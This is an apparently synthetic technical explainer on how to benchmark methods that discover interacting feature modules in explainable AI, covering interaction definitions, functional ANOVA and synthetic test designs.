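# Benchmarking the discovery of feature modules in explainable AI without known interactions

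## Feature modules and why the right answer is usually unknown

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to describe how a trained model arrives at its predictions. Most of its methods score input variables one at a time. A smaller family reports modules, which are groups of variables that the model uses together. Module-finding methods are hard to check on real data because nobody has a list of the correct modules.

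### Four house prices

A trained model is a function that a learning algorithm has fitted to past examples. It takes the values of input variables, called features, and returns a prediction. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* uses a model that predicts a house's price from two features, size and location. Each feature has two values, so the model can make only four predictions.

| | Small house | Big house |
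|---|---|---|
| Bad location | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Good location | 200,000 | 300,000 |

The starting price is that of the small house in the bad location. A good location adds 50,000 whatever the size, and a big house adds 100,000 whatever the location. These two amounts are the main effects, the part of each feature's influence that does not depend on the other. Together with the starting price, they reproduce every cell, so the model is additive.

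Suppose the big house in the good location cost 400,000 instead of 300,000, and the other prices stayed the same. Size would then add 100,000 in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one, so no single number would describe its effect. The extra 100,000 is an interaction, a departure from additivity. A signed sum of the four prices detects it: 400,000 − 200,000 − 250,000 + 150,000 = 100,000. The same sum is zero for the original table. *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives a geometric interpretation of this sum, which is zero when a flat plane passes through all four points.

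Two features can have a large joint effect without interacting. In the original table, the big, well-placed house costs 150,000 more than the starting house. This is more than either feature adds alone, but the features don't interact. People often confuse the two in practice. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, point out that many audits of bias in language models flag a combination of identities when it fares worse than each identity alone, which can happen when two separate effects simply add up.

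An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction. SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, switches the features from reference values to their actual values one after another and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. For the 400,000 house, with the small, badly placed house as reference, SHAP gives 150,000 to size and 100,000 to location. Each attribution is the feature's main effect plus half of the interaction. An additive model with main effects of 150,000 and 100,000 would produce the same attributions. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) describes how the method loses this information by spreading the interaction over the features involved, so that features with similar scores may play entirely different roles.

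### Three things called a module

The oldest use of the word "module" requires no predictive model. Biologists who study gene expression compute correlations between genes and call clusters of highly associated genes modules. A typical example is *Muscle Fibers, Free Amino Acids, and Enhanced Mitochondrial Function*, a study of meat quality in Tibetan pigs. Machine-learning researchers do something similar to shorten a long list of features. *Quantum Community Detection for Data Analysis* (2026) describes methods that build a network of features, weight the links by correlation or a similar measure, split the network into groups and keep one or more features from each.

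A second kind of module consists of features whose attributions rise and fall together across predictions. These modules depend on the model and the attribution method as well as the data.

The third kind is a set of features that interact. Tsang and colleagues define a function as containing an interaction among a set of features if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature of the set. For two features, this means that no functions *g* and *h* satisfy *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *g*(*x*₁) + *h*(*x*₂).

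A small example shows how the three differ. Take five features, each coded +1 or −1 with equal frequency. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₅ agree in 90% of the rows, as do *x*₃ and *x*₄, and there is no other dependence among the five. The model is *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄, which ignores *x*₅. If SHAP fills in missing features with values from other rows, *x*₁ and *x*₂ receive the same attribution in every row, half of their product. The attributions of *x*₃ and *x*₄ equal their own values, and *x*₅ always gets zero.

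| Meaning of "module" | Groups in the example |
|---|---|
| Correlated in the data | {*x*₁, *x*₅} and {*x*₃, *x*₄} |
| Attributions rise and fall together | {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₃, *x*₄} |
| Joint effect not additive | {*x*₁, *x*₂} |

The effects of *x*₃ and *x*₄ simply add, and their attributions vary together only because their values do. A method that clusters attributions will report this pair along with the interacting one, and nothing in its output will distinguish the two.

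Published work supports separating dependence between features from interaction. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) examines toy systems in which independent features interact, and concludes that dependence is not a suitable proxy for interaction. *SAILS* (2026), which tests for interactions with one chosen feature, covers the opposite case. It correctly classifies a pure noise feature as non-interacting even though that feature is strongly correlated with the chosen one.

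Correlation and interaction can hide each other. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) constructs a target *Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + √6·*X*₁*X*₂, where the two features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance of *Y*, and both together explain all of it. The sum of two independent features gives the same figures. In the constructed example, the interaction adds joint predictive power, but the correlation makes part of each feature's information redundant, and the two amounts cancel. A score based only on how well subsets of features predict the target therefore cannot distinguish this case from one with no cooperation.

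### How methods look for modules

The most basic approach scores every pair of features. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic does this with partial dependence, which sets the two features to chosen values in every row, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this over a grid of values gives a table like the one for houses. Subtracting the row mean and column mean from each cell, then adding back the overall mean, isolates the interaction. In the changed house table, this leaves 25,000 in every cell, with alternating signs. The squared H-statistic is the share of the table's variance that this remainder accounts for, which is about 7% here if the four kinds of house are equally common.

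Scoring pairs of features ranks the pairs but does not group the features into modules. Fifty features make 1,225 pairs to rank. Gao and Sun (2026) note in *Beyond Interaction Scores* that ranking methods leave the user to choose the cutoff, often by keeping a fixed number of top pairs, although a high score may reflect only noise in the training sample.

Other methods search for whole sets. Tsang and colleagues compute the four-corner sum for every pair and merge pairs that overlap. They reason that whenever a larger set interacts, all of its subsets do too, so the set can be found from its pairs. But interacting pairs do not imply that the larger set interacts. In the function *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃, two pairs interact and the three features together do not, yet merging returns all three as one group. Tsang and colleagues accept this to keep explanations compact. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford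 and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. It starts from an influential pixel, adds pixels that interact strongly with it, and stops at a size limit, while a separate segmentation of the image keeps the groups spatially coherent.

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, look for the best partition of the features. They first test each pair of features statistically and link the pairs where the test finds an interaction. Among the partitions these links permit, they choose the one whose groups' separate contributions add up most closely to the model's actual prediction, with a penalty on the number of pairs inside groups to avoid putting every feature together. The tests matter because the number of possible partitions grows very quickly, and ten features already allow 115,975. For one day in a bike-rental dataset, the method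 grouped season, humidity and temperature (a dry, fairly warm winter day) and, separately, weekday and wind speed (a calm Saturday).

### Modules of Influence

The remaining approach clusters a network of features. Moradi (2025), in *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, builds that network from attributions instead of raw data and calls the method Modules of Influence.

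The procedure begins with a trained model and an attribution method such as SHAP. Moradi applies the method to *n* predictions and stores the results in a matrix with one row per prediction and one column per feature, so each column holds one feature's contributions across the dataset. By default, the procedure then drops the signs, so a contribution of −3 counts the same as +3.

The next step is to compute a similarity score for every pair of columns. The default is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of the two columns' entries, divided by the lengths of both columns. It reaches 1 when the absolute attributions of two features are proportional to each other in every row. But in a linear model with independent, normally distributed features, two unrelated features still score about 0.64. In the five-feature example, each of the four features in use has an attribution of constant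 size, so all their pairs score exactly 1 and the default cannot separate *x*₁ and *x*₂ from *x*₃ and *x*₄. Moradi offers a signed correlation as an alternative, which separates the two pairs perfectly. Other options include mutual information and a count of how often two features both have unusually large attributions.

Nearly every pair of features has some similarity, so the procedure prunes weak links. It keeps a link only if each feature is among the other's *k* most similar features, with a suggested *k* of 10 to 30. This step removes nothing from a table with eleven or fewer features, because each feature has at most ten neighbours. Moradi also divides each link's weight by the square root of the product of the two features' total link weights, which keeps a few dominant features from acting as hubs.

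A community-detection algorithm called Leiden then splits the network into groups with heavy links inside and light links between them. The usual measure of such a split is modularity,

*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σ (*W*ᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/2*m*),

where the sum runs over pairs of features in the same group, *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight of their link, *d*ᵢ is the total weight of feature *i*'s links, and *m* is the total weight in the network. The subtracted term is the weight to expect if links fell at random between features with those totals. Moradi chooses *k* and the fineness of the split by rerunning the procedure on resampled data and favouring the settings whose modules change least, according to a stability index. At the end, the attributions of a module's features add up to a single attribution for the module.

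Every feature belongs to exactly one module, whether or not it affects the output. In one of Moradi's worked examples, the largest of the twelve modules holds 43 features with almost no influence on the output. The rule also prevents a feature from belonging to two modules, even if it interacts separately with members of both.

Moradi describes modules as features that "frequently co-activate, compensate, or interact", which covers all the cases that the five-feature example separates. The procedure measures only co-activation, and tests for interactions between modules in a separate step. Moradi acknowledges that the groups depend on the attribution method, its reference data and the choice of similarity, and that they are hypotheses for further study. The paper's comparison methods include one that clusters raw correlations and one that clusters SHAP interaction scores. Comparing the methods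 therefore partly means comparing the three meanings of "module", and which method scores best depends on which meaning the benchmark rewards.

### Why real data carry no answer key

Image recognition benchmarks have labels because people can look at a photograph and name the animal. People can't identify feature modules just by looking at the data. For example, an insurer's claims records contain no description of the process that causes accidents.

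*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes truth about a model's behaviour from truth about the process behind the data. An analyst can query a fitted model without limit, but even exhaustive querying does not produce a usable answer key. For a single bike-rental prediction with ten features, Xu and colleagues show a full decomposition over all 1,024 subsets of features, in which 751 values are non-zero. Gao and Sun explain that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair, even when the data contain none, because it also fits noise. To get a shorter list of interactions, people have to choose a threshold for what is large enough to matter.

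Training a different model can also change the answer. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines accurate models of different types that disagree in their attributions. It proves that when the true function contains an interaction, neither limited data nor randomness in training accounts for the disagreement between types. Correlated features add more ambiguity. If *x*₅ is nearly a copy of *x*₁, a model may partly represent the interaction of *x*₁ and *x*₂ through *x*₅ and *x*₂. The model then contains a real interaction between *x*₅ and *x*₂ that is absent from the true function.

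Human expectations cannot replace a known right answer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of heat-map explanations for images, calls ground truth on real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined" because a network may classify a bird by its background without the researcher knowing this in advance.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They can prove what a method must return under stated assumptions. They can also plant known interactions in synthetic data and count how many a method recovers, or plant them in real data, as Rahul and colleagues did with the answers of language models. Removal tests replace a module's values with uninformative ones and measure how much the model's output or accuracy changes. Repeating the discovery on new data shows whether the same modules reappear, and Gao and Sun do this by training a second model on separate rows. The two also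 add the selected pairs to an otherwise additive model and measure its error on held-out data. Expert knowledge offers a partial reference, and Gao and Sun compare their results on French motor insurance with the actuarial literature. Researchers also compare explanation methods with one another. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) does this through the predictors that the explanations induce, but Oh cautions that agreement between two methods cannot establish that either is faithful to the model.

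## Theory: what a correct module could mean

A benchmark needs a set of correct answers to score against, and feature modules have more than one possible set. Suppose a method reports that vehicle age and region interact. This could be a claim about accidents or about the model an insurer has trained to predict them, and it can be true of the model but false of the accidents.

Data-level truth is the set of interactions in the process that generated the data. Model-level truth is the set of interactions in the fitted model, whether or not that process contains them. Someone auditing a loan model needs model-level truth, including any interaction the model learned from noise, because such an interaction can also lead the model to reject an applicant. A biologist looking for genes that work together needs data-level truth and uses the model only to find them. The two truths are the same when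 the model has learned the process perfectly, which rarely happens.

### Testing explainers at both levels

Oh built an experiment around this distinction, using artificial functions of eight features with known interactions, such as *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 5*x*₃*x*₄. Oh first applied the explanation methods to the true function, as if it were the trained model. Data-level and model-level truth are identical in this case, so every mistake comes from the explanation method. Oh then trained a random forest, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a neural network on 3,000 noisy rows from each function, and applied the methods to those models.

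For each explained prediction, a method ranks all 28 pairs of features. The score, precision@k, is the share of the top *k* pairs that truly interact, where *k* is the total number of truly interacting pairs. Oh compares a new method with two existing ones. The first, k-SII, averages four-corner sums over many settings of the other features. The second uses the TreeSHAP algorithm to compute interaction values exactly for tree models.

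| Model explained | Oh's method | k-SII | TreeSHAP interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 | – |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.906 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 | – |

On the true function, Oh's method and k-SII both give a score of zero to pairs that do not interact. On the fitted models, the largest score for such a pair is between 0.02 and 0.05 standard deviations of the model's output.

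The drop from the first row to the others comes partly from the models and partly from the explainers. Oh observed that random forests had small interactions between features whose true effects add, which is an error in the model. But the methods also score differently on the same forest, and that difference must come from the explainers. Friedman's H-statistic is the clearest example. Its precision is perfect on the true function and 0.15 on the neural networks. The other methods, with their scores averaged over predictions, ranked every true pair first on the same networks, so the networks had learned the right interactions and the H-statistic missed them.

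There is also no independent record of which interactions the fitted models contain. Oh scores each method against the pairs in the true function, so a method loses points for reporting an interaction that is in the forest but not in that function. A precision of 0.94 is therefore a data-level score for the model and explainer together.

Another of Oh's tests comes closer to isolating the models. Oh's method labels how each feature acts in a prediction, for example whether the other features amplify its effect or switch it off. Oh compared the labels from fitted models with those from the true function. They agreed in 95% of cases when the method treated effects below a tenth of the output's standard deviation as inactive, but in only 60–70% when the limit was one hundredth. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns small effects, although a higher limit also makes agreement easier because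 more features are labelled inactive in both the fitted models and the true function.

### Correlated copies

The two truths can differ much more when features are correlated. Gao and Sun generated 20,000 rows in which the target contains the product *x*₀*x*₁ and some small main effects. They made *x*₂ a noisy copy of *x*₀, and *x*₃ a noisy copy of *x*₁, each with correlation 0.9. The copies are not part of the true interaction, so the pairs (*x*₀, *x*₃), (*x*₂, *x*₁) and (*x*₂, *x*₃) count as false.

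Gao and Sun's two-model method, LENS, keeps a pair if a second model trained on separate rows reproduces the first model's interaction strongly enough. With XGBoost and 50 features, LENS returned the true pair and two false pairs in 19 of 20 runs. The false discovery proportion (the share of reported pairs that are false) was 0.67. With a neural network, LENS returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs.

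The extra pairs in the XGBoost lists were not noise. Both models had learned them, at about a seventh of the true pair's strength. A small calculation shows why training does little to prevent this. Take the model

*f* = (7/9)*x*₀*x*₁ + (1/9)*x*₂*x*₁ + (1/9)*x*₀*x*₃,

in which each copy pair has exactly a seventh of the true pair's strength. If *x*₀ and *x*₁ are independent with variance 1, the model's predictions differ from *x*₀*x*₁ by a mean squared error of about 0.005. The random noise that Gao and Sun added to the target has a variance of 0.0625, so the model looks almost as good as the true product. But if someone changes *x*₂ and leaves *x*₀ alone, the output moves by an amount that depends on *x*₁. In this model, *x*₁ and *x*₂ interact.

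The XGBoost list therefore describes the model correctly, but two-thirds of it is wrong about the data. Gao and Sun use both standards. They define an interaction as real if a model trained by the same algorithm on new rows learns it again at a meaningful strength, so the copy pairs count as correct discoveries. But they compute the false discovery proportion against the generating function, where the copy pairs count as errors.

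A stricter cutoff removes true interactions along with copy pairs. LENS normally requires a pair to reproduce an interaction of at least 2% of the spread of the predictions. Raising this to 10% removed nearly all the copy pairs from the XGBoost lists, but it also removed 84% of the sizeable true interactions in Gao and Sun's other test functions. Lowering it to 1% brought copy pairs into the neural network's lists and raised the false discovery proportion there from 0.03 to 0.36 with 50 features, so the networks also used the copies, but more weakly.

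How much a model uses a copy also varies between experiments. When Oh made one feature a near-copy of another, the fitted models relied mainly on one of the two, and the copy was inactive in 72% of XGBoost's predictions. Gao and Sun suggest, but have not tested, that requiring two different kinds of model to agree would probably remove the copy pairs, along with any true interaction that only one kind of model can represent.

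### When the data cannot decide

Collecting more rows does not always reveal the data-level truth. If *x*₂ were an exact copy of *x*₀, the products *x*₀*x*₁ and *x*₂*x*₁ would be equal in every row, and nobody could tell from the data which one produced the target.

Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, study this problem in neural networks for time series, where one variable can scale the effect of another. Correlation causes part of it. Suppose the target is *A*(*x*₁) + *B*(*x*₂), and let *m*(*x*₁) be the average of *B*(*x*₂) among rows with a given value of *x*₁. The same target can be written as

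[*A*(*x*₁) + *m*(*x*₁)] + [*B*(*x*₂) − *m*(*x*₁)].

The part of *x*₂'s effect that *x*₁ predicts now looks like an effect of *x*₁. Interactions can leak between features in the same way.

Gaps in the data cause the rest. If the observed rows cover few of the possible combinations, different interaction structures can agree on every row but disagree on the unobserved combinations. In the table of house prices, suppose nobody has ever sold a big house in a good location. The other three prices are equally compatible with a fourth price of 300,000, which would mean no interaction, and one of 400,000, which would mean a large interaction. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) makes the same point about sparse categorical data in general, and attributes the ambiguity to which combinations occur in the data, not to the method of analysis.

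Kuskova and colleagues propose a check to run before fitting a model. It computes the effective rank of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Air-quality data from Beijing varied in enough directions, and the interactions were stable. Financial volatility data varied in too few directions to recover any interactions. Data on countries' development also passed the check, yet separate fits found different interactions, so passing does not guarantee that stable interactions exist.

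### The scale of the output

Whether two features interact depends on the scale chosen for the model's output, even when the model is completely known. Suppose a model predicts 10 insurance claims when neither of two risk factors is present, 20 with the first alone, 30 with the second alone and 60 with both. The four-corner sum is 60 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 20, so the factors interact. But the first factor always doubles the prediction and the second always triples it, so on a logarithmic scale the sum is log 60 − log 20 − log 30 + log 10 = 0 and the factors do not interact.

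Models that predict probabilities raise the same issue. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) shows that a treatment effect that is constant on the log-odds scale has to vary on the risk scale. If an exposure triples everyone's odds of illness, a person with a 10% risk goes to 25%, an increase of 15 percentage points, while a person with a 50% risk goes to 75%, an increase of 25 points. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, for the logarithm of the risk and for log-odds.

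Published evaluations use different scales. Oh explains classifiers through their predicted probabilities. Gao and Sun measure interactions in log-odds or, for motor insurance, in the logarithm of the claim rate, because insurance tariffs are additive on that scale. A logistic model without interaction terms generally has real interactions on Oh's probability scale, but on Gao and Sun's log-odds scale it is a null design, meaning a test case in which every reported interaction is false.

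Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the predictions. Suppose a model predicts 10 with neither factor present, 20 with either one alone, and 10 with both. The first factor then raises the prediction when the second is absent and lowers it when the second is present. Stretching or compressing the scale cannot change those directions. Coarser operations such as rounding can create interactions in an additive model.

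### Replacement values

Most methods measure an interaction by replacing the values of some features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of doing this. Baseline replacement uses one fixed reference value per feature. Marginal replacement takes values from the data regardless of the values of the unchanged features. Conditional replacement takes only values that occur together with the values of the unchanged features.

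Whether an interaction exists can depend on the choice. One example is explaining the prediction of the additive model *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ at *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1, when both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9.

| Features kept | Average prediction, marginal | Average prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1.9 |
| *x*₂ only | 1 | 1.9 |
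| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Four-corner sum | 0 | −1.8 |

Fumagalli and colleagues derive the general formulas for linear models with two normally distributed features. The marginal interaction is always zero, but the conditional one is generally nonzero when the features are correlated. The −1.8 in the example reflects redundancy. Once an analyst knows that *x*₁ is 1, the expected value of *x*₂ is already 0.9, so learning *x*₂ adds little.

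Marginal replacement shows how the model responds when somebody changes an input, while conditional replacement shows what a feature's value reveals about the prediction, given how the features occur together. Marginal replacement also requires predictions for feature combinations that may never occur, which complicates removal tests. In Oh's test with correlated features, marginal replacement recovered the true pair more accurately. Conditional replacement, which Oh approximated with nearby training rows, had a precision of 0.79 for the random forest and 0.84 for XGBoost. An answer key copied from a formula favours marginal replacement, because the formula does not include how the features are distributed.

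With baseline replacement, the reference values affect the size and sign of an interaction. For the product *x*₁*x*₂, the interaction is (*x*₁ − *b*₁)(*x*₂ − *b*₂), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the references. At *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 3, with *b*₂ = 0, the interaction is 6 if *b*₁ is 0, zero if *b*₁ is 2, and −6 if *b*₁ is 4.

### Order and the functional ANOVA

Statisticians have a standard way to divide a function among sets of features, called the functional ANOVA (for "analysis of variance"). It writes the model as a constant, plus a part for each feature, plus a part for each pair, and so on up to the full set:

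*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + …

For independent features, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give the part that belongs to a set *S* as

*f*ₛ = Σ (−1)^(|*S*|−|*T*|) E[*f* | *X*ₜ],

where the sum runs over all subsets *T* of *S*, the bars count features, and E[*f* | *X*ₜ] is the average prediction when the features in *T* have known values. For a pair, this becomes

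*f*₁₂ = E[*f* | *x*₁, *x*₂] − E[*f* | *x*₁] − E[*f* | *x*₂] + E[*f*],

which is the four-corner sum with averages in place of single predictions.

When the features are independent, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the model. In the house table with the 400,000 price, if all four kinds of house are equally common and prices are in thousands, size contributes 5,625 to the variance, location 2,500 and their interaction 625. The interaction's share of the 8,750 total is the 7% that the H-statistic gave earlier. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* proves that the constant and the one-feature parts together form the best additive approximation of the model, so no additive explanation could capture the remaining variance.

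When features are independent, this clearly defines the correct modules. A set of features is a module if its part is not zero. Tsang and colleagues' method merges the three features in *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃ into one group, but the three-feature part is zero, so this group is not a module.

The key can still differ from what someone would expect from reading the formula. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal frequency. The other two features interact in one direction when *x*₃ is +1 and equally strongly in the opposite direction when it is −1, so their table contains only zeros after averaging over *x*₃. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the functional ANOVA has only a three-feature part. Gao and Sun acknowledge that LENS cannot detect such a term, because it tests tables averaged over the other features.

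Under Tsang and colleagues' definition, which involves no averaging, all three pairs interact. Some benchmarks, including ten functions that Gao and Sun use, split every higher-order term into pairs and label all the pairs as true. A method that examines averaged pairs will miss some of these pairs by design.

Which features interact depends on their distribution as well as on the formula. One of Oh's test functions is 10*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, with features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each feature averages 0.5, so averaging over *x*₃ leaves 5*x*₁*x*₂, in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ still interact. In the full decomposition, single features account for 73% of the variance, pairs for 24%, and the three-way interaction for less than 3%. If the features were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the same formula would be entirely a three-way interaction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*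 (2019) therefore defines interactions relative to a stated distribution of the features.

A pairwise benchmark ignores sets of more than two features, and how much it misses as a result depends on the model. Ferrere and colleagues found that parts with one or two features often captured most of the variance across their datasets and models.

### When features depend on each other

The formula for *f*ₛ fails when features are correlated. Applied to *x*₁ + *x*₂ with correlation 0.9, it gives one-feature parts of 1.9*x*₁ and 1.9*x*₂ and a large pair part of −0.9(*x*₁ + *x*₂), even though the model is additive. The variances of the three parts sum to about 10.3, while the model's variance is 3.8.

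When features are independent, it is enough to require that each part of the decomposition averages to zero over each of its own features. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that this requirement is not enough when features are dependent. Ferrere and colleagues explain that conditional averages no longer isolate pure interactions in that case.

The usual repair, which Ferrere and colleagues credit to Stone, Huang and Hooker, replaces it with a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. Each part must be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller subset of its features. The parts for *x*₁ and *x*₂ may still be correlated with each other, but the part for the pair must be uncorrelated with every function of *x*₁ alone or *x*₂ alone. For *x*₁ + *x*₂, the pair part is then correctly zero.

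The repaired decomposition is unique if the features fill a box of possible values and their density has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero throughout the box. The lower limit means that no region of feature combinations in the box can be empty. The house table without big houses in good locations violates this condition.

Even when the answer is unique, correlation between features can reduce a planted interaction's share of the variance almost to zero. Suppose the model is *x*₁*x*₂ instead of the sum. The pair part accounts for all of the variance if the features are independent, but only about 1% if their correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are nearly equal in most rows, so their product is close to the square of either one, and two curves, one for each feature, reproduce the other 99%. A four-corner test with marginal replacement would still find the full product,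 since it also queries the model at points where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are far apart.

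## Building synthetic data with planted modules

An experimenter who writes the formula that generates the data knows its interactions exactly. This provides the missing ground truth, but the experimenter's choices of formula, feature distribution and score can each favour one kind of method over another.

### The parts of a design

A test might have ten features, with {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} as the planted modules. Features 7 to 10 are irrelevant, meaning the formula does not use them. The experimenter then chooses a function within each module. Both *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃ connect the same three features, but the first contains only a three-way interaction if the features are independent and average zero, while the second contains no three-way interaction. A method that examines only averaged pairs can therefore score zero on the first and perfectly on the second.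 The experimenter may also add functions between modules, such as *x*₃*x*₄, but these connect groups that are separate in the answer key.

A program can make these choices at random. Xu and colleagues use between 4 and 100 features and draw the size of each group from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. About 43% of the non-empty groups hold a single feature, and about 8% hold more than three. Within a group, the generator either multiplies the features or takes the sine of their sum, with random weights. It then sums the groups' outputs, so features in different groups don't interact.

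A realistic formula also has main effects, which make the test harder. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, point out that an ordinary neural network can create spurious interactions while fitting main effects. Noise limits how accurate any model can be. *SAILS* adds noise with a fifth of the true function's variance, so even a perfect model explains only 83% of the variance in the target. A model trained on few rows is also more likely to miss a weak interaction or learn a false one from noise. *SAILS* uses 1,000 rows, while Tsang and colleagues use 30,000.

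To find out what makes a method fail, the experimenter changes one setting at a time and holds the rest fixed. This is harder than it sounds for correlation, which also weakens a planted product such as *x*₁*x*₂. If both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation *ρ*, the interaction's share of the product's variance is

((1 − *ρ*²) / (1 + *ρ*²))².

This share falls to 36% at *ρ* = 0.5 and to the 1% mentioned earlier at *ρ* = 0.9. If a method's score drops as the correlation rises, the method may be confusing the correlated features, or the interaction may have become too weak to find. Multiplying the product by a constant separates the two explanations. A factor of about 1.5 at *ρ* = 0.5, or 7 at *ρ* = 0.9, restores the variance of the non-additive part.

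Random variation between runs is another reason for caution. *SAILS* repeats each setting 30 times, while Tsang and colleagues run ten trials and drop the highest and lowest scores. Moradi uses only three random seeds. A standard 95% confidence interval from three results extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, so only large differences between methods would be detectable.

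### Null designs

An additive formula with strong, curved main effects and correlated features makes a more demanding null design than replacing the target with random numbers. Random targets are the simplest option, but they make the test too easy because they leave no main effects that a model could turn into spurious interactions.

Whether a design is null also depends on what "module" means. Correlation and interaction can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of design.

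| | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Additive formula | Nothing to find | Correlated groups only |
| Formula with interactions | Interacting groups only | Both kinds of group |

Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, build two tests, each with only one kind of feature group. In the first, the target is *X*₁³*X*₂ plus noise, the two features are independent, and only SHAP interaction scores pick out the pair. In the second, the target is *X*₁ alone, *X*₂ is a noisy version of *X*₁³, and only correlation picks out the pair. Both methods work correctly in both tests, but they measure different things.

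Their other recipes for redundant features include *A*² and |*A*|, where *A* is the feature that drives the target. If *A* is distributed symmetrically around zero, both have zero correlation with *A*, although *A* determines them completely. Zero correlation doesn't guarantee independence, so a designer who wants independent features has to generate them independently.

The cell with both correlated and interacting groups is most informative when each correlated group contains features from different interacting groups. Suppose {1, 2} and {3, 4} interact, while {1, 3} and {2, 4} are correlated. A method that groups features by correlation will then return different modules from one that groups them by interaction. If the same features were both correlated and interacting, the two methods would return the same modules and the test could not distinguish them.

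### The functions F1 to F10

Many studies reuse ten formulas from the paper by Tsang and colleagues, which introduced a method called Neural Interaction Detection. Each formula draws on ten features. F10, for example, is

sinh(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + arccos(tanh(*x*₃ + *x*₅ + *x*₇)) + cos(*x*₄ + *x*₅) + sec(*x*₇*x*₉).

Each term is a non-additive function of the features inside it, so the interacting sets are {1, 2}, {3, 5, 7}, {4, 5} and {7, 9}. Features 6, 8 and 10 are irrelevant. The table lists the interacting sets in all ten formulas and how many of the 45 possible pairs are true interactions, counting every pair within a set as one.

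| Function | Interacting sets | True pairs |
|---|---|---|
| F1, F2 | {1,2,3}, {3,5}, {2,7}, {7,8,9,10} | 11 |
| F3 | {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5,7,8} | 9 |
| F4 | Those of F3, and {1,4} | 10 |
| F5 | {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6,7}, {8,9,10} | 8 |
| F6 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6,8}, {8,9,10} | 8 |
| F7 | {1,2}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,6,7,8}, {7,9} | 14 |
| F8 | {1,2}, {3,5,6}, {3,4,5,7}, {7,8,9} | 12 |
| F9 | {1,2,3,4,5}, {5,6}, {6,7,8}, {9,10} | 15 |
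| F10 | {1,2}, {3,5,7}, {4,5}, {7,9} | 6 |

The features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, except in F1, which comes from a 2004 paper by Hooker and uses that paper's ranges. Tsang and colleagues train on a third of the 30,000 rows and use the rest for validation and testing.

The suite covers many shapes of interaction, but it was not designed to vary one property at a time. F7 and F10 differ in set size, overlap, interaction strength and the kind of curve, so any of these could explain a difference in a method's scores on them. F3 and F4 are the exception, because F4 is F3 plus the term (*x*₁*x*₄)². The labels also come from reading the formulas, and some of the labelled interactions are very weak in the data.

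F5 is the only formula whose sets do not overlap. A method that puts each feature into exactly one module cannot return the right answer for the other nine formulas. In F1, the overlaps link eight of the ten features into one chain, so merging sets that share a feature would produce a module of eight.

Since all ten formulas use independent features, they also cannot show whether a method confuses correlation with interaction.

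### Adding correlation in SAILS

*SAILS* tests for interactions with one chosen feature, *x*₁, and its simulations change the setting in steps. Nine features each range from −1 to 1, and the last three are irrelevant. In Setting I the features are independent, and the formula has main effects and five interactions with *x*₁:

*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁exp(*x*₃) + *x*₁²*x*₄ + *x*₁²log(|*x*₅| + 1) + sin(π*x*₁*x*₆).

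Setting II keeps the formula and correlates some of the features. Setting III returns to independent features and adds a three-way term, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Setting IV then adds two more complicated higher-order terms.

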